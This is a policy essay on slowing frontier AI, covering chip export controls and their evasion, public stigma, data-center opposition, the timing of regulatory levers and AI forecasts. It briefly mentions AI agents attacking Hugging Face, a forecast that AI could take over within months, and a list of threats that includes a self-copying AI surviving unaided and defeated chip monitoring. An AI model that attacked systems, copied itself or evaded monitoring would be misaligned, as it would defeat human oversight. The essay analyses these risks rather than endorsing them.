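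For AI chips, the United States has found a partial substitute for CoCom's veto. It claims authority over chips made anywhere in the world with American software or tools, which includes nearly all advanced ones. European governments resisted a similar claim during the Cold War, when buyers often had other suppliers. The claim works better now because the factories that make the best chips cannot easily replace American technology.

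### Four years of changing rules

The current controls began in October 2022 and have changed direction several times since.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | China needs a license for the best AI chips and for equipment to make advanced chips | Tighter |
| October 2023 | The rules cover chips that Nvidia had redesigned to stay under the first limits | Tighter |
| December 2024 | The rules add high-speed memory and more equipment | Tighter |
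| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule plans licenses for most of the world and for some model weights | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China, needs a license | Tighter |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July and August 2025 | The administration allows H20 sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue | Looser |
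| December 2025 and January 2026 | It agrees to consider sales of the much stronger H200, with 25 percent going to the government | Looser |
| November 2026 | Chinese companies' use of chips abroad needs a license, and sales to five more countries do too | Tighter |

The first rules restricted only chips that exceeded both a limit on speed and a limit on how fast they could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and kept selling chips to China. DeepSeek used 2,048 of the redesigned chips to train the base model behind its breakthrough of January 2025. By then the United States had banned further sales, but the chips were already in China.

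Licensed sales can undo much of what a limit achieves. By the measure in the American rules, an H200 has more than six times the processing performance of an H20. A government that licenses sales of such chips for a share of the revenue is no longer trying to keep its rival as far behind as possible. CoCom's exceptions could weaken its limits in a similar way, although its members didn't openly charge for them. Permission to sell did not always lead to sales, because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, partly to protect the market for Chinese chips.

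### The machines that make the chips

Controls on manufacturing equipment have been steadier. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. After talks with the United States in early 2023, Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment that July. The Netherlands did the same in September for the more advanced models of ASML's older type of machine, and added two more models a year later.

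Chinese companies bought whatever chipmaking machines they still legally could. China accounted for about 36 percent of ASML's sales in 2024, much of it from orders placed before the rules tightened. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip that the Chinese company SMIC had made on older machines. The chip showed that China could make advanced chips this way, but the method takes more steps and tends to spoil more chips, which makes it harder to produce millions of them.

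Huawei also got chips from Taiwan through an intermediary. TSMC, the leading chipmaker, thought it was making them for another Chinese firm. CSIS, a US think tank, reported that TSMC had made more than two million of the main components for Huawei's AI chips before anyone noticed. As in the Toshiba case, the buyer received something other than what the authorities had approved.

### How far behind is China?

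Computing power is the most direct measure of the controls' effect. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. It estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, had about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

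Controls probably explain a good deal of this. Without them, Chinese companies could have filled Horinger with Nvidia chips, and SMIC could have bought better machines. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But this comparison covers only two sites. Parrack estimated that the United States as a whole had nine times as much computing power as China, and some of that lead comes from American companies' earlier start and larger budgets.

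A large lead in chips gives a country only a modest lead in time. At the rates in the earlier example of a market crash, a ninefold lead in chips puts a country about a year ahead, or only about five months ahead if algorithms improve as fast as in Barnett's high estimate. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at 4 to 8 months. That is near the low end of the range calculated from chips alone, even though the United States also has the world's strongest AI companies. China may be getting more from its chips, or getting help from elsewhere.

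Chinese chips are also becoming good enough for some work. In December 2026, TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* reported DeepSeek's statement that Huawei's Ascend 950 already handled substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. Training is more demanding, but if Huawei's chips can handle customers' requests, DeepSeek can save its Nvidia chips for training.

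### Smuggling, renting and copying

The research firm SemiAnalysis says its data show that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is enough power for roughly a million H100s. Even if the true figure is half that, smuggling has supplied far more than a few university laboratories. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records of one investigation in Singapore to find out whether officials mishandled it.

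Until November, a Chinese company could also rent chips it was not allowed to buy, if the chips were in another country. The new American rule closes much of this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a license if they know a data center will give companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 760 H100s, which would need roughly four years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations at the speed assumed for the draft treaty. The rule counts the combined capacity of linked data centers, so it avoids the mistake GAO found in the old limits on single computers.

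The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on. It exempts qualifying companies with American headquarters. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. As in 1985, some of the cost falls on trade with friendly countries.

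Companies can get around chip controls without importing any chips through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September, three US security agencies accused six companies of distillation on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

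In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official calls distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Companies can close suspicious accounts, but a patient buyer can open more, and a company that offers a model to the public cannot easily keep the model's answers from competitors.

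A country that distills its AI models, training them on the outputs of a leading country's models, depends on the leader's progress. Restricting the follower's chips limits how large a model it can train and how many customers it can serve, but it can keep up on many tasks as long as the leader's public models keep improving. Chip controls don't slow that improvement. If the leader slowed its own AI development, both countries would slow down.

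### One chokepoint, two uses

Refusing to sell chips to China mainly changes who gets them. Suppose factories can make 100 chips a year, of which American companies would buy 80 and Chinese companies 20. If the government forbids the Chinese sales and American companies buy those 20, they have 25 percent more chips and the world total stays the same. The most capable model might then arrive sooner. Consistent with this, China's share of Nvidia's sales fell from 26 percent in the year to January 2022 to 13 percent in the year to January 2025, while Nvidia's total sales almost quintupled.

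Export controls could slow the frontier indirectly if losing a large market led chipmakers to invest less, or if American companies felt less pressure to hurry. But chipmakers have had enough other customers so far, and American companies are still racing each other.

To slow everyone, governments would have to limit how many chips factories make or restrict who may use them, including their own companies. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI chips, and factories would add 100 this year, 200 next year and 400 the year after. The stock would reach 800 units in three years. If governments held production at 100 units a year, the stock would take three years to reach 400 instead of two, and seven years to reach 800 instead of three, so the delay would grow the longer the cap lasted. A production cap would not affect chips already installed or stop algorithms from improving.

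A more selective way to slow AI would be to ship new chips only to monitored data centers, as the draft treaty proposes. Barnett expects tracking new chips to be considerably easier than tracing those already sold. In 1991, the National Academies' subpanel suggested a similar approach for exported computers, with surprise inspections, remote monitoring and a way to switch machines off. A buyer that broke the rules could also lose the maintenance it depended on. If governments offered China chips on these terms, it would have a reason to accept inspectors, which it lacks when it is denied chips outright.

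But denying China chips weakens this option over time. Every year that China cannot buy Nvidia's chips, its companies and government have more reason to build a separate supply, which the United States and its allies would not control. Smuggling is also a problem, because smuggled chips leave few records for inspectors to check. Controls on manufacturing equipment strengthen the option, at least for a while. They also push China to develop its own machines, but Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. A government that cared only about being able to slow AI later might therefore restrict the machines tightly and sell monitored chips more freely, while one that feared losing the race next year would restrict both.

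Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". These aims are compatible if China believes it can earn relief from the controls, but they conflict if the controls are meant to keep China behind regardless of what it agrees to. The Netherlands and Japan have so far given up some sales to China. Using export controls to slow everyone would require them, along with Taiwan and South Korea, to give up sales to their best customers and closest ally.

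The rule on rented chips is an early test of how much denying chips to Chinese developers slows them. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or risk further restrictions. If Chinese developers relied heavily on rented chips, their next large models should come later or fall further behind American ones on tests that distillation does not help with. If they keep pace, then smuggled chips, Huawei's chips or better algorithms are making up for the lost access. Neither result would show that AI as a whole had slowed, which researchers would have to judge from total chip production and the dates of the largest American training runs.

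## Can stigma attach to a technology that a billion people use?

Stigma is disapproval that makes it damaging to be associated with an activity. It can work through anyone a developer depends on, whereas export controls work through a few suppliers. Disapproval matters to a developer only when the people who disapprove can withhold something it needs, such as their labor, their money or a building permit.

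Employees who disapprove of a technology can refuse to work on it. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video, and about a dozen resigned. Google let its contract expire, but other companies took over the work. Customers can switch if a good substitute exists. Investors can sell their shares, although this only changes who owns the company unless so many sell that it struggles to raise money. Local officials can refuse a permit, but only in their own area. Stigma becomes much more powerful once legislators act on it, because a law also binds people who don't disapprove.

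### The taboo on using nuclear weapons

A taboo is stronger than a stigma because people follow it without weighing costs and benefits. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005) that such a taboo now covers any use of nuclear weapons, including small ones on a battlefield. The smallest American warhead of the 1960s could explode with about the same force as the largest conventional bomb the United States dropped on Afghanistan in 2017, but only using the warhead would break the taboo.

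Tannenwald (2007) studied four occasions when American leaders considered using the bomb, and found that fear of retaliation, the usual explanation for the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945, is inadequate. It is a poor explanation for American restraint in Vietnam, for example, because North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons, though its allies did. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state evidently felt constrained by a norm they disliked. According to the minutes of a White House meeting that year, they agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons.

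Tannenwald attributes the taboo's growth partly to a worldwide grassroots movement against the bomb and partly to Cold War power politics. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* notes that she also credits countries without nuclear weapons and the United Nations with helping to make the use of these weapons illegitimate.

Leaders may also have had little military reason to use the bomb. Before the 1991 Gulf War, General Colin Powell had his staff study the nuclear options and learned that seriously damaging one Iraqi armored division in the desert would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. Even if Tannenwald is right, the taboo restrained only the use of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads while the taboo was taking hold.

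### How thin is the public's taboo?

*Atomic Aversion* (2013), by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, tested whether ordinary Americans hold the nuclear taboo. Participants read a mock news story about an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria, which the United States could attack with conventional or nuclear missiles. Either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. The nuclear attack always had a 90 percent chance of success, while the conventional attack's chance varied between groups.

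| Chance that the conventional attack works | Share who preferred the nuclear attack |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | About 19 percent |
| 70 percent | About 39 percent |
| 45 percent | About 51 percent |

Many participants switched to the nuclear attack when it offered a clear advantage. If most people followed a taboo, few would have switched. About half still preferred the conventional attack when it was only half as likely to work, but opponents of nuclear use also seemed to be judging consequences, mainly the risk of setting a precedent for attacks on the United States or its allies.

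Sagan and Valentino posed a harsher choice in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In their scenario, the United States is fighting a ground war against Iran and expects to lose 20,000 more soldiers if it marches on Tehran. It could instead try to shock Iran into surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on a city, killing 100,000 civilians. About 56 percent of participants preferred the bomb. In another group, which read that the bomb would kill 2 million civilians, about 48 percent preferred it. Close to 60 percent in each group said they would approve if the president ordered the bombing.

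These experiments are better evidence about voters than about leaders, who must also consider allies, generals and the enemy's next move. But they undermine the idea that a president holds back because the public would never forgive a nuclear attack. They also suggest caution about polls on AI, because people may stop objecting to a technology once they learn what they would gain from it.

### Human cloning had few customers to lose

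In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult sheep's cell. Within two weeks, President Clinton barred federal funding for cloning human beings and asked private researchers to hold off. Nineteen European countries signed a ban in January 1998. In a 2001 Gallup poll, 88 percent of Americans called human cloning morally wrong. The United States never passed a federal law against it, but no one anywhere has credibly reported a cloned baby.

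Low demand could explain this almost as well. Most infertile couples can use in vitro fertilization (IVF) or donated sperm and eggs, so few people have a strong reason to want a clone. The method also worked poorly at first. Dolly was the only lamb to come from 277 reconstructed eggs, and no one cloned a monkey from a body cell until the late 2010s. A company would have had to risk miscarriages, sick children and perhaps prison to serve a tiny market.

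But there was some demand for human cloning. In 2009 Panayiotis Zavos, a fertility doctor, said he had placed cloned embryos in four women, none of whom became pregnant. Some people also pay companies around $50,000 to clone a dog they loved. Stigma probably helped keep demand for human cloning low, because hardly any respectable scientist would do the work needed to make it safe enough to sell.

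Like cloning, IVF disturbed many people before it worked. The first IVF baby was born healthy in July 1978, and in a Gallup poll soon afterward about 60 percent of Americans supported the procedure. More than 10 million IVF births have followed. IVF could help millions of couples who badly wanted children, and their demand overcame much of the stigma. The stigma against cloning never had to withstand that kind of demand, so cloning is good evidence that disapproval can keep a market from forming, but not that it can shut down a thriving one.

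### What made disapproval last

With both nuclear weapons and human cloning, anyone could tell when someone had broken the norm. A bomb is either nuclear or not, and a cloned baby is easy to define, even though the research leading up to one is not.

Each also had a vivid event that the public remembered. AI Impacts finds that opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima accident, and opponents of vaccine challenge trials still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades. But nobody can count on the public to draw a particular lesson. Chernobyl was a strong argument for better reactor designs, yet many people took it as an argument against any reactors.

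Few people used either technology in their daily lives, but cigarettes show that stigma can also attach to a widely used product. About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965, and under 12 percent did in 2021. Stigma contributed to the decline, along with taxes, smoking bans and strong evidence that cigarettes killed the people who smoked them. But the decline took more than half a century, and a frontier AI model may endanger strangers while being very useful to its user.

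Opponents of AI have at least four possible targets, which meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Target | Is the line clear? | Who would give something up? | Likely effect on frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | No, because nobody has built it | Developers and their investors, and people who might have benefited | Could slow it, mainly through law |
| Data centers | Yes | Developers, landowners and local taxpayers | Could slow it if sites or electricity are scarcer than chips, but otherwise moves it |
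| Chatbots for children | Fairly, since a rule can set an age | Children, parents and schools | Almost none |
| AI in general | No | Everyone who uses it | Little, unless customers leave in large numbers |

### Superintelligence has no users yet

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 pause letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI scientists, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon. More than 800 people had signed when the statement appeared, and over 100,000 had within weeks. In a poll the institute released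 with the statement, 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or that nobody should ever build it.

Superintelligence resembles human cloning in 1997 because nobody would have to give up a product they already use. It is also the only one of the four targets that concerns frontier development. Stigma could make it harder for a company to hire researchers, or it could lead to a law such as Senator Sanders's proposed ban.

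It is hard to draw a line between superintelligence and the AI people already use. A cloned baby would have been an obvious break from ordinary fertility treatment, but a company may reach superintelligence by improving a model that millions of people already use at work. The word is also becoming less frightening, and less useful as a name for something forbidden, as companies and politicians apply it more broadly. Meta named a research division Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and President Trump now calls the whole technology "Super Intelligence", which includes tools that help with homework.

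In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) doubt that slogans will slow AI. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments. It could act as a witness that rival developers and countries all trust. It would also let people weigh the downsides of a slowdown before giving an opinion, which polls rarely do. But it could not stop a training run unless governments agreed to follow its advice.

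### Protecting children changes the product

Disapproval of children's chatbot use has quickly led to restrictions. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. In September 2026 the two largest American school districts announced bans on student use of generative AI, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students.

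School bans can be short. New York City blocked ChatGPT on school devices in January 2023 and dropped the ban that May. Students can use the same models at home. Even a lasting ban would cut developers' income only slightly, and they could keep training models for adults.

### Data centers are easier to stop, and to move

Opponents have had much more success with data centers. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year, roughly the same scale as in all of 2025. The second-quarter count was 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Those 45 made up more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter.

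Figures for the third quarter come from a different company, Relae, and include only cancellations. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that opposition stopped 16 projects worth an estimated $64 billion, compared with 7 projects a year earlier. Local governments denied permission for 7 of the 16 and stopped 4 with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other 5.

Voters have been just as hostile. On November 3 they backed limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot contests (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*). The results included five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. More than half of the contests were in Ohio, where a poll found that 71 percent of residents favor a temporary ban on new data center construction (cited in Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared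 across 10 states*).

Some governments now restrict data centers before any developer has applied to build one. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes an Arkansas county that adopted a moratorium through 2031 without a specific project to oppose. New York has a year-long statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the very large kind that cloud and AI companies build.

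Most of this opposition is about living near a data center or paying for its electricity, rather than about AI risk. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz 2026) lists voters' concerns as electricity costs, local control and the rapid spread of AI infrastructure. In a Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37 percent of respondents said they would support a new data center in their area. Support fell to 23 percent if the data center added $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12 percent if it added $50.

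In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity that its data centers would not raise residents' bills. People who object to data centers because of higher bills may accept them on those terms. Such promises cost companies money, but they do not help people who oppose data centers in order to prevent an AI catastrophe.

Counts of blocked projects can also overstate what opponents achieve. Exponent (2025) noted that several large projects listed as blocked or canceled in an earlier count by Data Center Watch had faced no opposition from local groups. The company had withdrawn one proposal and submitted a similar one nearby. Even when opposition is the cause, developers usually cancel during land purchase, zoning or planning, according to the Uptime Institute (2026). In the cases it describes, they had not yet built anything, so they could take most of their money elsewhere.

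Data center construction has meanwhile kept growing. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports record construction in the first half of 2026, with Atlanta overtaking Northern Virginia, long the largest market. S&P Global forecasts that American data centers will draw 82.3 gigawatts from utilities in 2026, about 18 gigawatts (28 percent) more than in 2025. The 25 projects that opponents stopped in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*. That is about a quarter of one year's growth, though the canceled projects would probably have taken several years to reach full power.

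It is hard to tell how much of the remaining delay opposition causes. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites an estimate that up to half of the world's data centers planned for 2026 could be late, but shortages of power and grid equipment also cause delays. SemiAnalysis rejects claims of such widespread delay and says it found many sites on schedule.

Local opposition can slow frontier training if developers are short of sites or electricity, because some chips will then have nowhere to run. If developers are short of chips instead, the chips meant for a canceled site will go to another building. Suppose computing capacity would otherwise double every year, and opponents permanently prevent a fifth of each year's additions. Capacity would then grow by 80 percent a year and take about three and a half years, instead of three, to reach eight times its present level. Frontier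 training would be delayed by less than those six months or so if companies gave their largest runs priority and made customers wait.

A national moratorium, which some leading House Democrats urged in November, would be much harder to avoid than a county's. Companies could still build abroad, though they would need electricity there and, in some countries, American licenses for the chips. Data centers already under construction might escape it too. EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) reports that most projects planned for 2027 are already progressing and those planned for 2028 or later face more regulatory risk.

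### People dislike AI and use it more

Disapproval of AI in general is widespread. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 percent of American adults held that view in the AP-NORC poll of October 2026. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, the main reason President Trump gives for not slowing down.

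The disapproval also crosses party lines. In a YouGov (2026) poll around the start of June, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. But disapproval has not obviously grown since the start of the year. In February, 63 percent of Americans gave that answer, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The two organizations worded their questions differently, but the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face does not seem to have been the kind of vivid event that changes public opinion.

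Use is rising at the same time. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) finds that the share of Americans who never use AI in their personal lives fell from 51 percent in April 2025 to 38 percent that November. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) finds that about one in four adults now use a chatbot every day. People who use AI but want it slowed are not necessarily hypocrites. Any one of them who gave up a chatbot would lose a useful tool and have no noticeable effect on the pace of AI, even though subscriptions collectively help pay for the next model.

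Some critics of AI want public disapproval directed at its use rather than its development. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) urges people to reject the idea that AI's spread is inevitable, and asks for clear rules on where employers may monitor workers or replace human decision-makers. Such rules could slow adoption in offices and schools, but they would affect training only indirectly, through developers' sales.

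Politicians can act on broad disapproval even if users don't change their habits, and general hostility makes specific restrictions easier to pass. Researchers could test how firm that hostility is by adapting the nuclear experiments. They would ask randomly chosen groups whether to allow a superintelligence project, keeping the risk of catastrophe the same but describing a different benefit to each group, such as cheaper goods, a cure for cancer or a lead over China. If support stayed low however large the benefit, the opposition would be close to a taboo. If support rose steadily with the benefit, developers could weaken the opposition by promising more.

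## Can any lever act in time?

Public hostility slows a technology only when somebody with power acts on it, which has taken from two weeks to almost a decade. The table gives one case for each lever, and each case is timed from an event that alarmed people. A binding rule is one backed by legal penalties or the loss of funds.

| Lever | Triggering event | Time to first restraint | Time to binding rule |
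|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rules | German doctors link thalidomide to birth defects, November 1961 | None, because the FDA was already holding the application | About 10 months |
| Liability | A television documentary blames the DTP vaccine for brain damage, April 1982 | About 2 years, when manufacturers began to quit | Never, and Congress limited the lawsuits in 1986 |
| Withdrawal of funding | Accidents at federal laboratories, from June 2014 | 4 months | 4 months, for federally funded virus experiments only |
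| Norms among researchers | Biologists learn of an easy way to splice DNA, June 1973 | 13 months | 3 years, for scientists with NIH grants |
| Moratoria and test bans | Fallout from an American bomb test sickens a Japanese fishing crew, March 1954 | 4 years 8 months | 9 years 7 months |
| Export controls | Nvidia offers China chips just under the US limits, November 2022 | 11 months | 11 months |
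| Public stigma | Scientists announce the cloned sheep Dolly, February 1997 | 2 weeks | 4 years in the first European countries, never in US federal law |

The times depend heavily on which event they are counted from. Most Americans first heard about thalidomide in July 1962, and Congress passed the drug law less than three months later. If the test ban treaty was mainly a response to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, it took a year. The table also leaves out technologies that alarmed people but were never restrained, so it makes the levers look faster than they are.

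### What made some levers fast

The drug law was quick because Senator Estes Kefauver had introduced a bill in April 1961, mainly to bring down drug prices, and the FDA already existed to enforce it. President Clinton could act on cloning within two weeks because he needed only an order to the agencies that paid for research. The test ban was slow because rivals had to agree on it. The faster route also had a narrower reach, since the orders on cloning and dangerous viruses did not bind anyone who used private money.

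AI has some of these advantages. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its existing export-control powers to get two Anthropic models taken offline. Hashim and colleagues note that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the administration already does, so officials could build on existing practice.

New laws take longer. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models more than five years later. In the US, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If that summer's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, led Congress to pass the SAFE AI Act as quickly as thalidomide led it to pass the drug law, the act would become law around May 2027. Most of its measures would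 start 18 months later, around November 2028, and only its emergency powers could be used sooner.

### How much time AI leaves

If the shortest prominent forecasts are right, November 2028 is too late. Lifland and colleagues expect that in 2027 AI will be able to replace human AI researchers, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

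The forecasters' main evidence is METR's November assessment. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. The forecasters convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. When they keep only the model runs that match the new figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

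Tadepalli (2026) objects in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that faster AI research is not evidence that AI will soon master everything else, because doing so may require data from outside AI research. He also thinks Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. He distrusts the polls in which staff reported working up to 12 times faster, though he and others had used them to explain the acceleration. By his calculation, even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best models.

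OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to use its latest AI instead of an older model, GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40 percent, which Tadepalli calculates implies a speed-up of only about 1.3. That figure leaves out any help GPT-5.2 already gave, so the true speed-up is probably higher, as Tadepalli expects.

Other forecasts fall in between. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under half, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

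A survey conducted in April and May, before METR's assessment, produced much slower forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined this as AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If that happens, the median expert sees a 25 percent chance of it by 2039 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. Multiplying by the 80 percent chance that it happens at all gives roughly 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events, gave a median date of 2047, also assuming it happens.

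Recent AI progress has been faster than the slow forecasts predicted. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Fast forecasters have overestimated it, however. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their own scenario, and they later raised that figure to 75 percent.

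Forecasts can also change faster than laws. Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The next update (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*) barely changed anything, and the November jump came three months later. If a legislator waits for forecasts to settle before starting an 18-month process, the forecasts may move by more than 18 months in the meantime.

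We can't count on a disaster to make Congress act faster, either. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050. If the short timelines are right, dangerous AI could easily arrive before an event that would make lawmakers act.

### Could governments lose the ability to restrain AI?

Barnett argues that governments face a deadline even if they have not decided whether to restrain AI. He assumes they would restrain it much as the draft treaty proposes. He lists 15 developments that could make restraining AI harder or impossible, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

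| What the plan needs | What could go wrong | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Existing chips scatter, or chipmaking spreads to more places | With difficulty |
| | Operators learn to defeat chip monitoring | Yes |
| Effective training limits | Algorithms improve, or a new method needs far less compute | Almost impossible |
| | Training spreads across small clusters, or research restrictions fail | With difficulty |
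| No dangerous models | Someone trains one, releases one, or lets loose an AI that can copy itself and survive unaided | Almost impossible |
| Political will | Society comes to depend on AI, or world power shifts | With difficulty |
| | AI companies gain influence, states refuse inspections, or nobody enforces the rules | Yes |

The problems make each other worse. For example, better algorithms matter more if many chips are hidden, because the hidden chips can train more capable models. The worst development is the training of a dangerous model, because governments would then have to control every small cluster able to run it.

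The argument is strongest for algorithms, because people can't unlearn a discovery. Barnett says compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, then after about seven years a single H100, running at the speed assumed for the draft treaty, could match today's 10<sup>26</sup>-operation training run in a year. With sixtyfold annual gains, this would take only two years of progress. Governments would lose control well before then, because cheaters can use more than one chip.

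Several of his assumptions are open to question. The ratings are his own judgments. His plan aims at a very reliable halt, and he accepts that his measures matter less to governments that would settle for liability or reporting rules. Someone who wants only a year's delay from five American companies could still get it after many chips had scattered.

His category of dangerous models is also very broad, because it includes any model that can substantially help develop a more dangerous one. He treats existing systems as safe enough to keep running. But if METR is right about how much AI now speeds up Anthropic's research, some of them may already belong in the category, and part of the window for acting has closed.

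Popular support for AI looks less likely to prevent restraint than he feared, at least in the United States, where most people say AI is moving too fast and local voters keep rejecting data centers. But dependence on AI is growing. In December, Amazon made Anthropic's Claude available on customers' own premises for the first time, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Each installation adds a site that inspectors might have to visit.

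Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is, and concludes that governments should act early. That reasoning would apply in any year, so it cannot show that 2026 is the critical one. It does support steps that would do little harm if the danger turns out to be small.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Koh and Sanguanmoo use a model of speed limits to study how much to give up for the option of stopping later. The technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. People learn more as the firm scales the technology up, and also as time passes. The firm cannot scale back down, and it gains more from success or suffers less from failure than society does.

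An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. There are two periods, and the technology has a 30 percent chance of being bad. At full scale, society gains 10 units per period if the technology is good and loses 20 if it is bad, so full scale is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 unit per period on average.

| First period | What people learn by the second | Society's expected total |
|---|---|---|
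| Full scale | Too late to matter | 2 |
| Wait | Whether it is good or bad | 7 |
| Wait | Nothing | 1 |
| One-tenth scale | Whether it is good or bad | 0.1 + 6.4 = 6.5 |

In the last row, the second period is worth 6.4 instead of 7 because nobody can undo the trial. If the technology proves bad, one-tenth of it stays in use and does another 2 units of harm, so the average is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4.

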